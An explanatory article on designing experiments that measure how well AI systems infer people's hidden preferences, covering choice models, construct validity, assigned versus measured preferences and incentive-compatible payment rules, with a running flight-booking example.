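# Designing interactive experiments that measure how well AI infers hidden human preferences

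## What the experiment must show, and its parts

Preference-inference experiments test whether an AI system can work out what a person wants without being told in full. The person looks at some options and either talks to the AI or makes choices that it can see. The AI must then choose for that person, or predict their choice, from a set of new options. Economists and computer scientists both run these experiments, and both face the difficulty that an AI can often make the right choice without having learned the preference behind it.

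Take a traveller who has three flights to choose from. Call them Menu 1.

| Flight | Carrier | Price | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delta | $200 | two |
| B | JetBlue | $350 | none (direct) |
| C | United | $300 | one |

The traveller picks B and says "the JetBlue one". She may have chosen it because she likes direct flights, because she likes JetBlue, or even because she likes expensive flights (perhaps her employer pays, and she takes a high price as a sign of comfort). If an AI then books B, it has done what she asked, but that doesn't show it has inferred why she chose B.

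Suppose that she wants direct flights and cares about nothing else. This is her hidden preference. A hidden preference is what a person wants from a set of options, which the person or the experimenter knows but the AI does not see. The JetBlue name and the high price are then surface cues, features that predict a person's choice in the data at hand but are not the reason for it. Which features are surface cues depends on the person. A traveller loyal to JetBlue would choose the same flight because of the carrier, and the absence of stops would be a surface cue.

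Recovery means learning the preference well enough to predict choices where the surface cues no longer help. If the same traveller is offered a JetBlue flight with one stop and a direct Delta flight, both at $250, an AI that has recovered her preference books the Delta flight. If it has instead learned "she likes JetBlue", it books the wrong flight, and she could not have predicted this mistake from its record on Menu 1.

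Mistakes like this now cost money. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI announced a way for its agents to pay for purchases once the user approves. Approval is a limited safeguard, because our traveller would approve flight B whatever the AI believed about her. People also can't easily tell which AI understands them better, so this has to be measured. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent, and later choose from 13 new pairs. One agent received a person's earlier choices and another received the written instructions; both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each person also picked one of the two agents to decide for them. Excluding people for whom the agents did equally well, 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

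### Value, choice and belief

Most of these experiments rest on a simple model of the person. Its first piece gives every option a value:

u(x) = θ·φ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₖφₖ(x)

Here x is an option, such as a flight, and u(x) is its value to the person. φ(x) lists the option's k features as numbers, and θ lists the preference weights, which are the amounts each feature adds to or subtracts from the value per unit. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

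Three features are enough to describe the flights in Menu 1: whether the carrier is JetBlue (1 or 0), the price in hundreds of dollars, and the number of stops. Flight B is written as (1, 3.5, 0). A traveller who cares only about stops, and loses one unit of value for each, has θ = (0, 0, −1). For her, flight A is worth −2, B is worth 0 and C is worth −1.

People do not always take the option they value most, so the next piece turns values into probabilities:

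P(x | menu, θ) = exp(βu(x)) / Σ exp(βu(y))

The left side is the chance that a person with weights θ picks x from the menu, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every option y on the menu, including x. The number β (zero or more) sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the option they value most. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so choices cannot distinguish strong preferences (large weights) from consistent choosing (large β). Proofs show that choices can leave much more than this undetermined.

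The last piece is Bayes' rule, which describes how a belief about θ should change after a choice:

p(θ | x, menu) ∝ P(x | menu, θ) × p(θ)

p(θ) is the AI's belief before the choice, stated as a probability for each candidate θ, and p(θ | x, menu) is its belief afterwards. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to": one multiplies, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. After the next menu the new belief takes the place of p(θ), and so on for as long as the interaction lasts.

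The results below for Menu 1 are for β = 1 and an AI that starts by giving each of the three explanations a probability of one third.

| What the traveller likes | θ | Chance of picking B | Belief after the choice | Belief after the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flights | (0, 0, −1) | 67% | 37% | 28% |
| JetBlue | (1, 0, 0) | 58% | 32% | 49% |
| Expensive flights | (0, 1, 0) | 55% | 31% | 23% |

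The choice of B hardly changes the belief because, on this menu, B is the most likely choice under all three explanations. A more consistent traveller would not help. As β grows, the chance of picking B approaches 100% under each explanation, and the belief returns to one third each.

The last column needs one more assumption, about how people talk. Suppose the AI assumes that a JetBlue lover who has picked B will say "the JetBlue one" four times in five, and that anyone else will say it two times in five, since they could as well have said "the direct one". The remark then raises the probability of the JetBlue explanation to 49%. Given the two $250 flights, this AI would book the JetBlue one, which is wrong for a traveller who wants to fly direct. If it had assumed instead that people use whatever label picks out the flight, the remark would not have changed its belief. Both assumptions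 are reasonable. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight-booking game in which one player typed "jetblue one". The paper builds on the same formulas and treats such a remark both as a label for the flight and as evidence of what the speaker prefers.

Ellis and Huang's results suggest that a model this simple fits real people about as well as a strong language model does. They fitted a textbook model of the same form to each person's first 13 choices. In that model, a person's attitude to risk determines the value of each lottery, and choices follow those values with noise. It predicted 75% of the new choices correctly, compared with 74% for the agent that had seen the same 13 choices, a difference well within chance.

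The approach is also still in use. *From Weights to Words* (2026) estimates θ from choices between two options, using a version of the choice rule above known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. After each choice, people see plain-language statements of what the model would infer from it, which they can affirm or edit. On Menu 1, our traveller could immediately strike out "you like JetBlue".

The model's weak point is φ, the list of features. If she took flight B because it lands before noon, and arrival time is not on the list, no choice of weights will capture her reason. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*. They start from the assistance game, a formal setting in which a human and a machine act together and only the human observes θ. The usual versions require a designer to list the possible goals in advance. But a shopper who begins with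 "buy cake ingredients" may settle, after some questions, on a dairy-free vanilla cake for twelve, and a designer will not foresee every such change. Their alternative lets the set of goals grow during the conversation. This is more realistic, but it makes it harder to say exactly what the AI should have learned, so an experimenter who wants a clean test has reason to keep the list short and fixed.

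### When a score means recovery

Suppose an AI correctly predicts 80% of a traveller's later choices. Whether this shows that it has recovered the traveller's preferences depends on what psychologists call construct validity, the extent to which a score supports a claim about what the test was meant to measure. AI research has been lax about construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of it. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

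The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test itself. If a score is taken to mean only that the AI books acceptable flights from menus like Menu 1, it doesn't matter whether the AI has learned that the traveller wants to fly direct or has only learned to pick JetBlue. Both lead to the same booking as long as JetBlue is the carrier that flies direct. The claim that the AI knows what she wants also covers menus where the direct flight is on another carrier, so a score from menus like Menu 1 cannot support it.

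Messick also named two faults that an experiment on hidden preferences has to avoid. One is "construct-irrelevant easiness", where stray clues let people score well without the ability being tested. The other is "construct-irrelevant difficulty", where something unrelated to that ability lowers the score. So in a valid experiment, a high score must be hard to get without recovering the preferences, and a low score must not come from the person's noise or confusion.

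An AI can draw on many stray clues. It could get Menu 1 right by matching the word "JetBlue" to the list, or by assuming that most travellers prefer direct flights, which requires no knowledge of this traveller. The lottery experiment shows how well an AI can do with only general knowledge of people. In Ellis and Huang's data, an agent that knew nothing about the person still matched 65% of the new choices. The agent with access to past choices matched 74%, so only nine points reflect what it learned about the individual. On the easiest pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, that agent scored 99%, but almost anybody picks the better lottery there, so a correct prediction reveals almost nothing about the person choosing.

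Noise has the opposite effect and can make an AI look worse at inferring preferences than it is. The traveller in the table who likes direct flights picks B from Menu 1 only 67% of the time. An AI that knew her weights exactly would predict B and still be wrong about a third of the time, because her choices are inconsistent.

Confusion is harder to measure, but Ellis and Huang traced one form of it. Their agent that worked from written instructions matched 71% of choices, three points below the agent that worked from past choices. Either the AI used the text poorly or people wrote poor instructions. To find out which, they had Claude write instructions from each person's first 13 choices and gave those to a fresh agent. It matched 73%, which was not statistically different from the agent that had the choices themselves. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the instructions people wrote.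 Ellis and Huang also turned away anyone who failed a comprehension quiz and dropped six people whose instructions contained no information (one had written only "select A").

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favors an older view of validity over Messick's. On that view, a measure is valid if it correlates with measures of other things as theory predicts. The dispute matters a good deal for a quality like "reasoning", which nobody can observe directly. It matters less here because an experimenter who doubts that an AI has recovered a preference can offer the person a new menu, on which the suspected cue and the preference lead to different choices, and check whether the AI's prediction holds.

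### The parts

Each part of the experiment can cause one of the two conditions to fail. The experimenter can assign the traveller a preference for direct flights or measure the preferences she already has, and this choice determines what counts as the truth. Payment gives her a reason to act on that preference when she might otherwise click through without considering the options. The rules of the game determine who sees what, who may speak, and what the AI must do with what it hears. The test items are the menus, such as the pair of $250 flights, on which the AI must show what it learned. If the rules let the AI ask questions, it can learn preferences that her choices do not reveal, provided that it uses the answers and that asking does not change what she wants. The participants may be volunteers, paid crowdworkers or language models playing travellers, and these groups differ in how closely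 they behave like the people an AI will eventually serve. The score compares the AI's predictions with the truth, and interpreting it requires knowing what the same AI would have scored with no information about her and how consistently she chooses.

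## Where the true preference comes from: assigned or measured

To mark an AI's guess right or wrong, an experimenter needs to know what the traveller wants. The experimenter can give her an assigned preference by paying her to act on it ("the fewer stops your flight has, the more we pay you"), or estimate a measured preference, which is one she already has. Assigning a preference gives the experimenter an exact answer key, but the traveller may not behave like someone who really wants direct flights. Measuring avoids that problem, but the answer key is then an estimate and can be wrong.

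### Assigning a preference

The economist Vernon Smith worked out the theory of assigned preferences to study markets. To judge how well a market works, one has to know what the goods are worth to each trader, and in real markets nobody knows this. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, proposed using money to induce the values. The experimenter tells a buyer that one unit of a nameless good is worth $3 to her. If she buys it for $2.20, the experimenter pays her the 80-cent difference. She has no use for the good, but the payment gives her reason to bargain as if it were worth $3. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, explain that a researcher who has set every value can calculate the largest gain that trading could produce and compare it with the gain the traders made.

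An experimenter who tests an AI can do the same with flights. Suppose our traveller earns $1.50, minus 50 cents for every stop on the flight the AI books. On Menu 1, she earns 50 cents from flight A, $1.50 from B and $1 from C. Carrier and price don't affect her earnings. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much she cares about money. Let M(x) be what she earns from flight x and U(M) her utility from money. As long as U rises with M, the flight with the highest M(x) also has the highest U(M(x)), so B is the right answer whether the traveller is rich or poor.

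This only works under certain conditions, which Smith set out in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, goes through them for students:

- **Nonsatiation.** The traveller always prefers more money to less. This is rarely in doubt.
- **Saliency.** Her earnings depend on what she does, and she understands how. A flat fee for showing up is not salient, because she receives it whichever flight she ends up with.
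- **Dominance.** The payment outweighs everything else she cares about during the experiment. If she once had a miserable flight on JetBlue, an extra 50 cents may not be enough to make her ask for B over C.
- **Privacy.** She knows only her own earnings, since people who see what others earn may act out of generosity or rivalry. Suppose a human plays the assistant, as a comparison for the AI, and earns a bonus whenever the traveller accepts the first offer. A traveller who knows this may accept a flight with a stop to be kind.

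Dominance is the hardest of these to check, because nobody observes how much a participant minds the effort. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, therefore wrote utility as U(M, E), where M is money and E is the effort of earning it. Suppose the AI offers flight C, and our traveller would have to type another message to get B. If avoiding that message is worth 60 cents to her, she will take C and forgo the extra 50 cents. Under the answer key, the AI is wrong, although she got what she wanted once her effort is counted. In market experiments, Smith addressed this problem by paying traders a small commission for each trade, 5 cents in two of the experiments.

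Experimenters could save money by asking people to pretend they have the assigned preferences, rather than paying them to act on those preferences. Smith thought such role-play could be informative, but expected its results to depend more than those of paid experiments on who ran the experiment, who took part and how complex the task was.

### What assigning gains and costs

If experimenters assign the preference, they can compute the best flight on any menu, including menus the traveller has never seen. They can also assign preferences at random, so that a retired teacher is as likely as a student to dislike stops. The AI then can't improve its guesses by using a person's age or job.

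Random assignment also produces preferences that few people have. In the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, each player's preference consisted of eight weights that stayed the same across menus. One player wrote "paying more is important i like the flight that is $64". Such a player is useful in a test because an AI that assumes everybody wants to save money would fail with them. But hardly any real traveller talks like that. The message reads like a list of weights put into English, and an AI could do well on such messages by converting them back into weights. Someone who really dislikes stops might instead complain about a connection she missed last year, and the AI would have to infer her preference from that.

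Participants may also forget the preferences they were assigned, or book the flight they would take themselves. Some persuasion researchers have had to drop games in which players did not follow their assigned values. In *Experimental methods*, a critical review of the field's rules, Gneezy (2026) argues that induced value theory largely ignores how payment interacts with the motives people already have.

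Smith's own defence was to keep the task abstract. He warned experimenters against giving the good a name such as "wheat", because participants might bring their own feelings about wheat. "JetBlue" is a poor label for the same reason. But abstraction can also make a task harder. Gneezy reports an experiment by Enke and colleagues with a logic puzzle that people solved about 20% of the time when it was about cards and colours, and about 60% of the time when it was about the drinking age in a bar. Raising the reward to several months' salary made no significant difference. An experiment in which people talk to an AI can hardly avoid words like "flight", so the experimenter has to check whether participants' own tastes are affecting the results.

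A simple check is to let participants choose from a few menus without the AI. If our traveller regularly picks the flight that pays her most, she understands her assigned preference and is following it. Participants who fail may need practice more than higher pay. As Cox and Sadiraj point out, higher pay can motivate someone who hasn't bothered to understand the task, but may not help someone who wrongly believes she understands it.

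Without such a check, a low score is hard to interpret. Smith (2002) notes in *Method in Experiment* that a test of any theory also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as adequate pay and clear instructions. If our traveller didn't understand that stops cost her money, an AI could read her messages perfectly and still book a flight that is scored as wrong.

### Measuring a preference

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which a researcher infers from what people choose. Ratings and reasons are stated preferences. If our traveller rates flight B nine out of ten, the experimenter learns that she likes it, but not why, and another person's nine may mean something else. If she explains that she took B because it was direct, the experimenter learns the reason, which her choice from Menu 1 left unclear. But people don't always know their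 reasons or write them down well, as the written instructions in Ellis and Huang's experiment showed.

When a choice has real consequences, the traveller pays for the flight and has to sit on it. People answer differently when nothing is at stake. Gneezy cites an analysis by Murphy and colleagues of 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they did pay. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. At that ratio, a traveller who says she would pay up to $135 extra to fly direct would pay only up to $100. If the direct flight costs $120 more, she would not book it, although her answer implies that she would.

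Gneezy concludes that real money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. A questionnaire may therefore be enough to establish that our traveller dislikes stops. But it is a poor way to measure how much she dislikes them relative to a higher price, which an AI most needs to know when a menu makes her trade one against the other. Asking people how sure they are may help. In one study Gneezy describes, people who were "definitely sure" they would buy something showed no detectable gap between what they said and what they did.

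Experiments usually use the person's choices as the answer key, partly for practical reasons. The AI typically has to choose for the person, so researchers can score its answer by comparing it directly with the person's own choice, without having to interpret a paragraph of text. But choices are only evidence of preferences, and are sometimes misleading.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that she eats every bag and orders larger ones, which she also eats. Although the pantry predicts her behaviour very well, she wants to get rid of it.

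They call this an inversion problem because the researcher observes behaviour and has to work backwards to the state of mind that produced it. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine's crew can turn echoes into distances only because the crew knows how sound travels through water. Similarly, a researcher needs some knowledge of how wants turn into actions to infer wants from actions.

The choice rule from the previous section is a small theory of this kind, and its random noise covers slips well enough. If our traveller sometimes clicks on the wrong flight, she will still pick the one she prefers most often, and with enough choices the AI will find out which it is. Temptation is different because it pushes in one direction. Suppose that, on reflection, the owner of the pantry values an apple at 0 and Doritos at −1, but that the sight of the bag adds 2. With β = 1, she takes the Doritos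 with probability

exp(−1 + 2) / [exp(−1 + 2) + exp(0)] ≈ 73%.

An AI that fits the simple rule to these choices concludes that Doritos are worth +1 to her, and more data of the same kind only makes it more certain. But if she orders her snacks a week ahead, with no bag in sight, the extra 2 disappears and the probability that she chooses Doritos falls to 27%. An experimenter who collects both kinds of choice can see that something other than her considered preference affects what she chooses. To say how much of the difference is due to temptation, the experimenter has to assume, based on psychology, that ordering ahead removes all the temptation.

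Habit can similarly mislead an AI. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of two Facebook algorithms. Feed, which ranks friends' posts by predicted engagement, placed posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people scroll through posts almost automatically but think before they add a friend. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The evidence relies on people's stated preferences being true, and people may be reluctant to admit a bias. However, that reluctance does not as easily explain why the two algorithms differed.

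Error can be systematic too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) includes false beliefs, poor planning and changes of mind over time in its model of the person. Suppose our traveller books flight C because she misread the page and thought it was direct. An AI that ignores her mistaken belief will infer that she doesn't mind stops, while one that takes it into account can infer that she wants to avoid them.

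Mistaking behaviour for preference does more damage once the AI acts on the mistake. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), models a media platform whose users have inconsistent preferences. More engagement can make these users happier or less happy, depending on how the platform changes its content. In some cases engagement rises steadily until users abruptly quit, so a platform that measured only engagement would appear to be succeeding until they left.

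Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing more automatic behaviours with less automatic ones. On social media, clicking takes little thought, while reading to the end or commenting takes more. Disagreement between these measures is a sign that choices may be a bad answer key. For our traveller, the experimenter could compare the flight she picks in ten seconds with the one she picks after a day's thought.

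### Is there one preference to find?

So far this has assumed that the traveller has a preference and that the difficulty lies in getting at it. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose "if they chose more deliberately and consciously", and immediately add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". If different careful measurements gave different answers, the experimenter would have to decide which of them the AI ought to match. (People may also form some preferences only while they talk to the AI.)

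Willingness to take risks is a good test case, since psychologists usually measure it with surveys and economists with lotteries. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used both on the same people and added a more realistic task. Everyone answered 30 survey questions on a seven-point scale, for instance about taking a skydiving class, and chose between various sure amounts and a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning $10. For the realistic task, one group described two dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to start a new career, and rated pairs of AI-written answers to them. One answer in each pair came from Grok 4.20, which tends to recommend risks, and the other from the more cautious GPT 5.6 Terra. A second group wrote advice on other people's dilemmas, and a language model compared the advice for riskiness.

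Base pay averaged $18 an hour. Participants also had a one-in-ten chance of a bonus that depended on one of their lottery choices, and the average bonus was about $6.30. No bonus depended on the survey, the ratings or the advice. Fish and colleagues started with 840 people and kept the 547 who passed checks for attention, comprehension and suspected use of AI. They gave the same kinds of test to 54 language models and kept the 29 that were capable and consistent enough.

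| Did this measure… | …predict this one? | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Riskiness of the advice preferred | Yes | Yes |
| Survey | Riskiness of the advice written | No | Yes |
| Lotteries | Riskiness of the advice preferred | No | No |
| Lotteries | Riskiness of the advice written | No | No |

The unpaid questionnaire predicted what advice people wanted, but the lotteries, which paid real money, did not. This doesn't show that questionnaires are better in general, because this one may have predicted the ratings because it resembles them. Both ask about everyday life and neither pays for the answer, while the lotteries concern sums of up to $10. A study that Gneezy cites found lottery choices more stable over time than survey answers. Both findings can be true, because a person can be consistent about small gambles even if her choices tell us little about how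 she thinks about her career.

Even among lottery tasks, the format can affect the result. Gneezy describes an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which men and women showed no significant difference in risk-taking when they filled in a whole list of lottery choices. When each person made only one choice from the list, women were clearly more cautious than men. Charness and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to confusion over the longer task, which would make the list a noisier measure of the same preference.

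Confusion doesn't easily explain the results for the language models. Claude Opus 5 gave a fairly adventurous answer about whitewater rafting, but preferred a guaranteed $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Fish and colleagues suggest that the survey measures openness to experience while the lotteries measure caution about money, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they got similar results when they used only the survey's financial questions.

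In a side result, the models were not detectably more likely to recommend the riskier option to people whose survey answers showed a taste for risk. The models weren't asked to infer what these people wanted, so this doesn't test whether they could. It does suggest that they don't noticeably fit their advice to a person's attitude to risk when they aren't asked to.

The safest course is to measure the preference in the same kind of decision that the AI will have to make. An AI that predicts our traveller's lottery choices has learned how she chooses between lotteries, but only a test with flights would show whether it can also predict if she would risk a tight connection to save $50.

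### Choosing a source, or combining them

| What the experimenter wants to know | Suitable source | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Can the AI learn a preference it could not have guessed? | Assigned at random | Participants ignore the assignment or merely recite it |
| Can the AI predict what this person will choose? | Measured from real choices of the same kind | Habits and errors count as preferences |
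| Does the AI know how much a feature is worth to her? | Measured from choices with real money | Small stakes may not carry over to large ones |
| Will she be glad of what the AI chose? | Measured from considered choices and later ratings | She may misjudge or misreport |
| Can the AI follow the way people talk about what they want? | Measured, with the person's own reasons | The answer key is inexact |

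An experiment can use both assigned and measured preferences. The simplest way is to test the same AI on the same menus with two groups, one with assigned preferences and one choosing for themselves. If the AI does much worse with the second group, it may be bad at understanding natural speech, or those people may choose less consistently. Asking them to choose again from some of the same menus helps to tell which.

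Researchers can also estimate preference weights from real travellers and assign each set to a different participant. The weights stay realistic, so if people who hate stops also tend to care little about price, the assigned preferences will keep that pattern. But the preferences will no longer be connected to the age or job of the person who holds them, and participants may still talk as if they were reading from a list.

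An experimenter can also add a known payment to a preference the traveller already has. Suppose she prefers a direct flight to an otherwise identical one with a stop, but switches once the experimenter offers her $60. Flying direct is worth about $60 to her, so the AI should be able to predict that she will refuse $40 and accept $80.

Where temptation or habit is likely, Kleinberg and colleagues propose collecting ordinary behaviour from everyone and more careful answers from a small sample. The experimenter can use the differences between behaviour and considered preference in that sample to correct inferences about similar people. In their example, 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less, so the AI should respond to the same empty bag with a different order for each.

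## Paying participants so that truthful answers serve them best

The traveller needs a reason to choose and answer truthfully, whether the experimenter assigns her a preference or measures one she already has. Smith's conditions ensure that she cares about the payment, but they do not specify which of her choices the experimenter should pay for. Paying for the wrong ones can give her a reason to misreport.

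A payment rule is incentive compatible if a participant does best by choosing or answering truthfully. Economists designing institutions such as auctions often accept rules under which the truth does at least as well as any lie. Healy explains that experimenters need the truth to do strictly better than every other answer, because they want to observe the preference itself. A flat fee doesn't achieve this, because our traveller would earn just as much by clicking at random.

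### Paying for one choice or for all of them

Paying participants for every choice leads them to choose options that go well together. Suppose a participant chooses between an apple and a left shoe, then between a banana and a right shoe. She would rather have a piece of fruit than a single shoe, but if she keeps everything she picks, she will take both shoes. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that she prefers a left shoe to an apple.

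Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2019), in *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries*, call shoes an extreme example and point out that risky bets can combine in the same way. Say our traveller chooses between $4 and a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads, then between another $4 and a bet that pays $10 if the same coin lands tails. She is cautious and would take $4 over either bet alone. But if she is paid for both choices, the two bets together guarantee her $10, while the two safe options give her only $8. She therefore takes both bets, and an AI that watches her will wrongly infer that she likes risk.

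Real flights have the same problem, since a second flight on the same weekend is worth nothing to her. The statistician Leonard Savage described a similar case in 1954, in which a man who feels hot can have a swim, a shower or a beer. Once he is sure of the swim, he chooses between the shower and the beer by which goes better with a swim. Savage credited his mentor W. Allen Wallis with the solution of letting chance decide which choice takes effect.

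In what economists call random problem selection, our traveller chooses a flight from every menu, and the experimenter draws one menu at random and gives her the flight she chose from it. Suppose there are three menus and she misreports on the second. If the experimenter draws that menu, she gets a flight she likes less. Otherwise she gets the same flight she would have got by answering truthfully, so she can only lose by misreporting.

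This argument relies on an assumption called monotonicity, or dominance. If one set of answers gives a participant something at least as good as another set does whichever menu comes up, and something better for at least one menu, she must prefer it. In 2018, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy proved that if this is all an experimenter assumes about people, paying for one randomly drawn choice is the only incentive-compatible rule, apart from small variations such as a draw that gives everyone a fixed $10. In 2019 they added that a few more rules become incentive-compatible if people treat the odds of the draw as known, but that hardly any experiment could use them. Without any such assumption, no rule is incentive-compatible once there is more than one choice. Paying for every choice is incentive-compatible only if a person's favourites from each menu also make the best bundle, which isn't true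 in the shoe example.

Practice was slow to settle. Healy tallied 59 experiments from leading economics journals as of 2011, of which 18 paid for every task and only 8 paid for one drawn at random. (Another 27 had only one task.)

Monotonicity is most doubtful when the options are themselves gambles. Healy gives an example that goes back to the economist Charles Holt. A gamble pays $3 or nothing with equal chances, and our traveller likes it more than $1 but less than $2. She chooses between the gamble and $1, then between the gamble and $2, and a coin decides which choice counts. If she answers truthfully, she has a 25% chance of getting nothing, but if she falsely takes the $1, she is certain to get $1 or $2. Someone who treats the whole experiment as one gamble and especially dislikes the chance of getting nothing may prefer to lie. Most choices between flights don't have this problem,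 although a flight with a tight connection is also a gamble.

### Random payment in practice

The proof also assumes that people don't make mistakes, but a small chance of payment may not be enough to keep them careful. Calford and Chakraborty (2025) tested this in *Validated RIS* with 1,003 people. Each person made 24 choices and then one more, which repeated one of the earlier questions. Participants didn't know in advance that it would be a repeat. A random draw decided whether the bonus depended on one of the 24 choices or on the last one alone, and participants learned the result before they made the last choice. For four questions, the table compares answers given among the 24 choices with last-choice answers from people who knew that only that choice counted.

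| Question | Answer measured | One of 24 choices | Only choice that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for sure, or an 80% chance of $7 | Took the safer option | 82% | 84% |
| The same choice, with a 25% chance of being carried out | Took the safer option | 74% | 69% |
| A 25% chance of $5, or a 20% chance of $7 | Took the safer option | 54% | 75% |
| Which picture has more black dots? | Correct | 61% | 84% |

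The differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. The dots result is easier to explain because everyone wants the right answer, so the payment rule can't have changed what people wanted. Instead, they tried harder when only that answer counted, spending a median of 57 seconds on the pictures rather than 20. When there were 24 choices, each had only a 1-in-48 chance of counting, so a right answer, which paid $5 more than a wrong one, was worth about 10 cents more on average.

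The result for the two small chances could also come from carelessness or a failure of monotonicity. Among people who knew that their last choice would not count, 45% took the safer option, which was not distinguishable from the 50% expected if they chose at random. On the first two questions, unpaid answers looked like paid ones, and random payment did no harm. Random payment therefore seems to work worst on questions where payment has the largest effect on answers.

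Random payment also distorted how answers to different questions were related in five of the six pairs that Calford and Chakraborty examined. This matters because an AI has to combine many choices to infer preference weights. Standard rational choice theory implies that a person who takes the safer option in the first row will also take it in the third. Under random payment, 59% of people were consistent in this way, but Calford and Chakraborty's corrected estimate was 69%. An AI trained on the uncorrected choices would partly learn the effects of the payment rule.

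Calford and Chakraborty list six earlier studies whose results are consistent with random payment being incentive compatible, five with evidence against it and two with mixed results, mostly with smaller samples. In one of the six supportive studies, 80 people learned which of their choices would count and could change it, and only two did. But showing people their earlier answer encourages them to stick to it.

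Random payment is still the best general rule available, and experimenters can take some precautions. Healy advises separating decisions as much as possible, since people who see all their choices in one list tend to treat them as a single decision. Using fewer menus and larger prizes should also make each choice matter more. Experimenters can copy Calford and Chakraborty's check by repeating one menu at the end and telling a random half of participants that only this choice will count.

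### Putting a price on a feature

Choices from a few menus show that our traveller prefers direct flights, but give only a rough idea of how much she would pay for one. In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a way to get an exact figure. Suppose she has a ticket for a flight with one stop, and the experimenter can upgrade her to a direct flight. She names the smallest amount of cash she would accept instead of the upgrade. A computer then draws an amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. If the draw is below her figure, she gets the upgrade. Otherwise she gets the drawn amount in cash.

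Suppose the upgrade is worth $60 to her.

| She names | If the draw is $50 | If the draw is $70 | Average value to her over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $50 in cash | $70 in cash | $66 |
| $60 | Upgrade, worth $60 | $70 in cash | $68 |
| $80 | Upgrade, worth $60 | Upgrade, worth $60 | $66 |

The figure she names determines only which draws she accepts in place of the upgrade. The draw itself sets the amount of cash, so she can't bargain for more by asking for $80. If she names $80 and the draw is $70, she misses out on $70 in cash and keeps an upgrade worth $60 to her. If she names $40, she has to give up the upgrade even when the draw is only $50. Naming her true value of $60 gets her the cash or the upgrade, whichever is worth more to her, at every draw.

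The mechanism has two weaknesses. First, small lies cost little. If she names $50 instead of $60, she loses 50 cents on average, so working out her exact value may not be worth the effort. Second, monotonicity can fail again if the item is itself a gamble. Healy describes a proof by Karni and Safra that some people would then name a higher price for a gamble they like less.

### When explaining the rule makes answers worse

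People may also misunderstand a rule that is correct in theory, or dislike the risks it exposes them to. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that this can happen even with the binarized scoring rule, one of the best-regarded rules in experimental economics. Experimenters use it when they ask people how likely they think something is. In a test of an AI, they might ask our traveller how likely the AI is to book the flight she wants.

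In Danz and colleagues' experiment, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants reported the chance that it was the red one. Someone who reported a chance of q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red, and with probability 1 − q² if it was blue. If the true chance of red is 80%, the possible reports include these:

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
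|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A truthful report gives the best overall chance. But a person who reports 70% loses only five points if the urn is red and gains fifteen if it is blue, which can look attractive to someone who doesn't weight the two cases by their likelihood.

Participants knew the true chance, so any other report was recognisably false. The experimenters also told everyone that an accurate report would maximise the chance of winning. When participants could see their exact winning chances on the screen, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% when they couldn't. The extra false reports leaned towards 50%, and one participant wrote that staying at 75% "was my best chance of making the most money". Another group, who saw their winning chances only after each round, became less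 truthful as they gained experience with the rule. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

These errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition and used the rule when asking people how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. Among participants who weren't told the details of the incentives, men were about 15 percentage points more confident than women after accounting for performance. Among those who were told, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

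Danz and colleagues conclude that a rule should also be incentive compatible in people's behaviour. They propose two tests, and the binarized scoring rule failed both. The first is that explaining the incentives should make people more truthful. The second is that most people who see only the payoffs should pick the theoretically optimal option.

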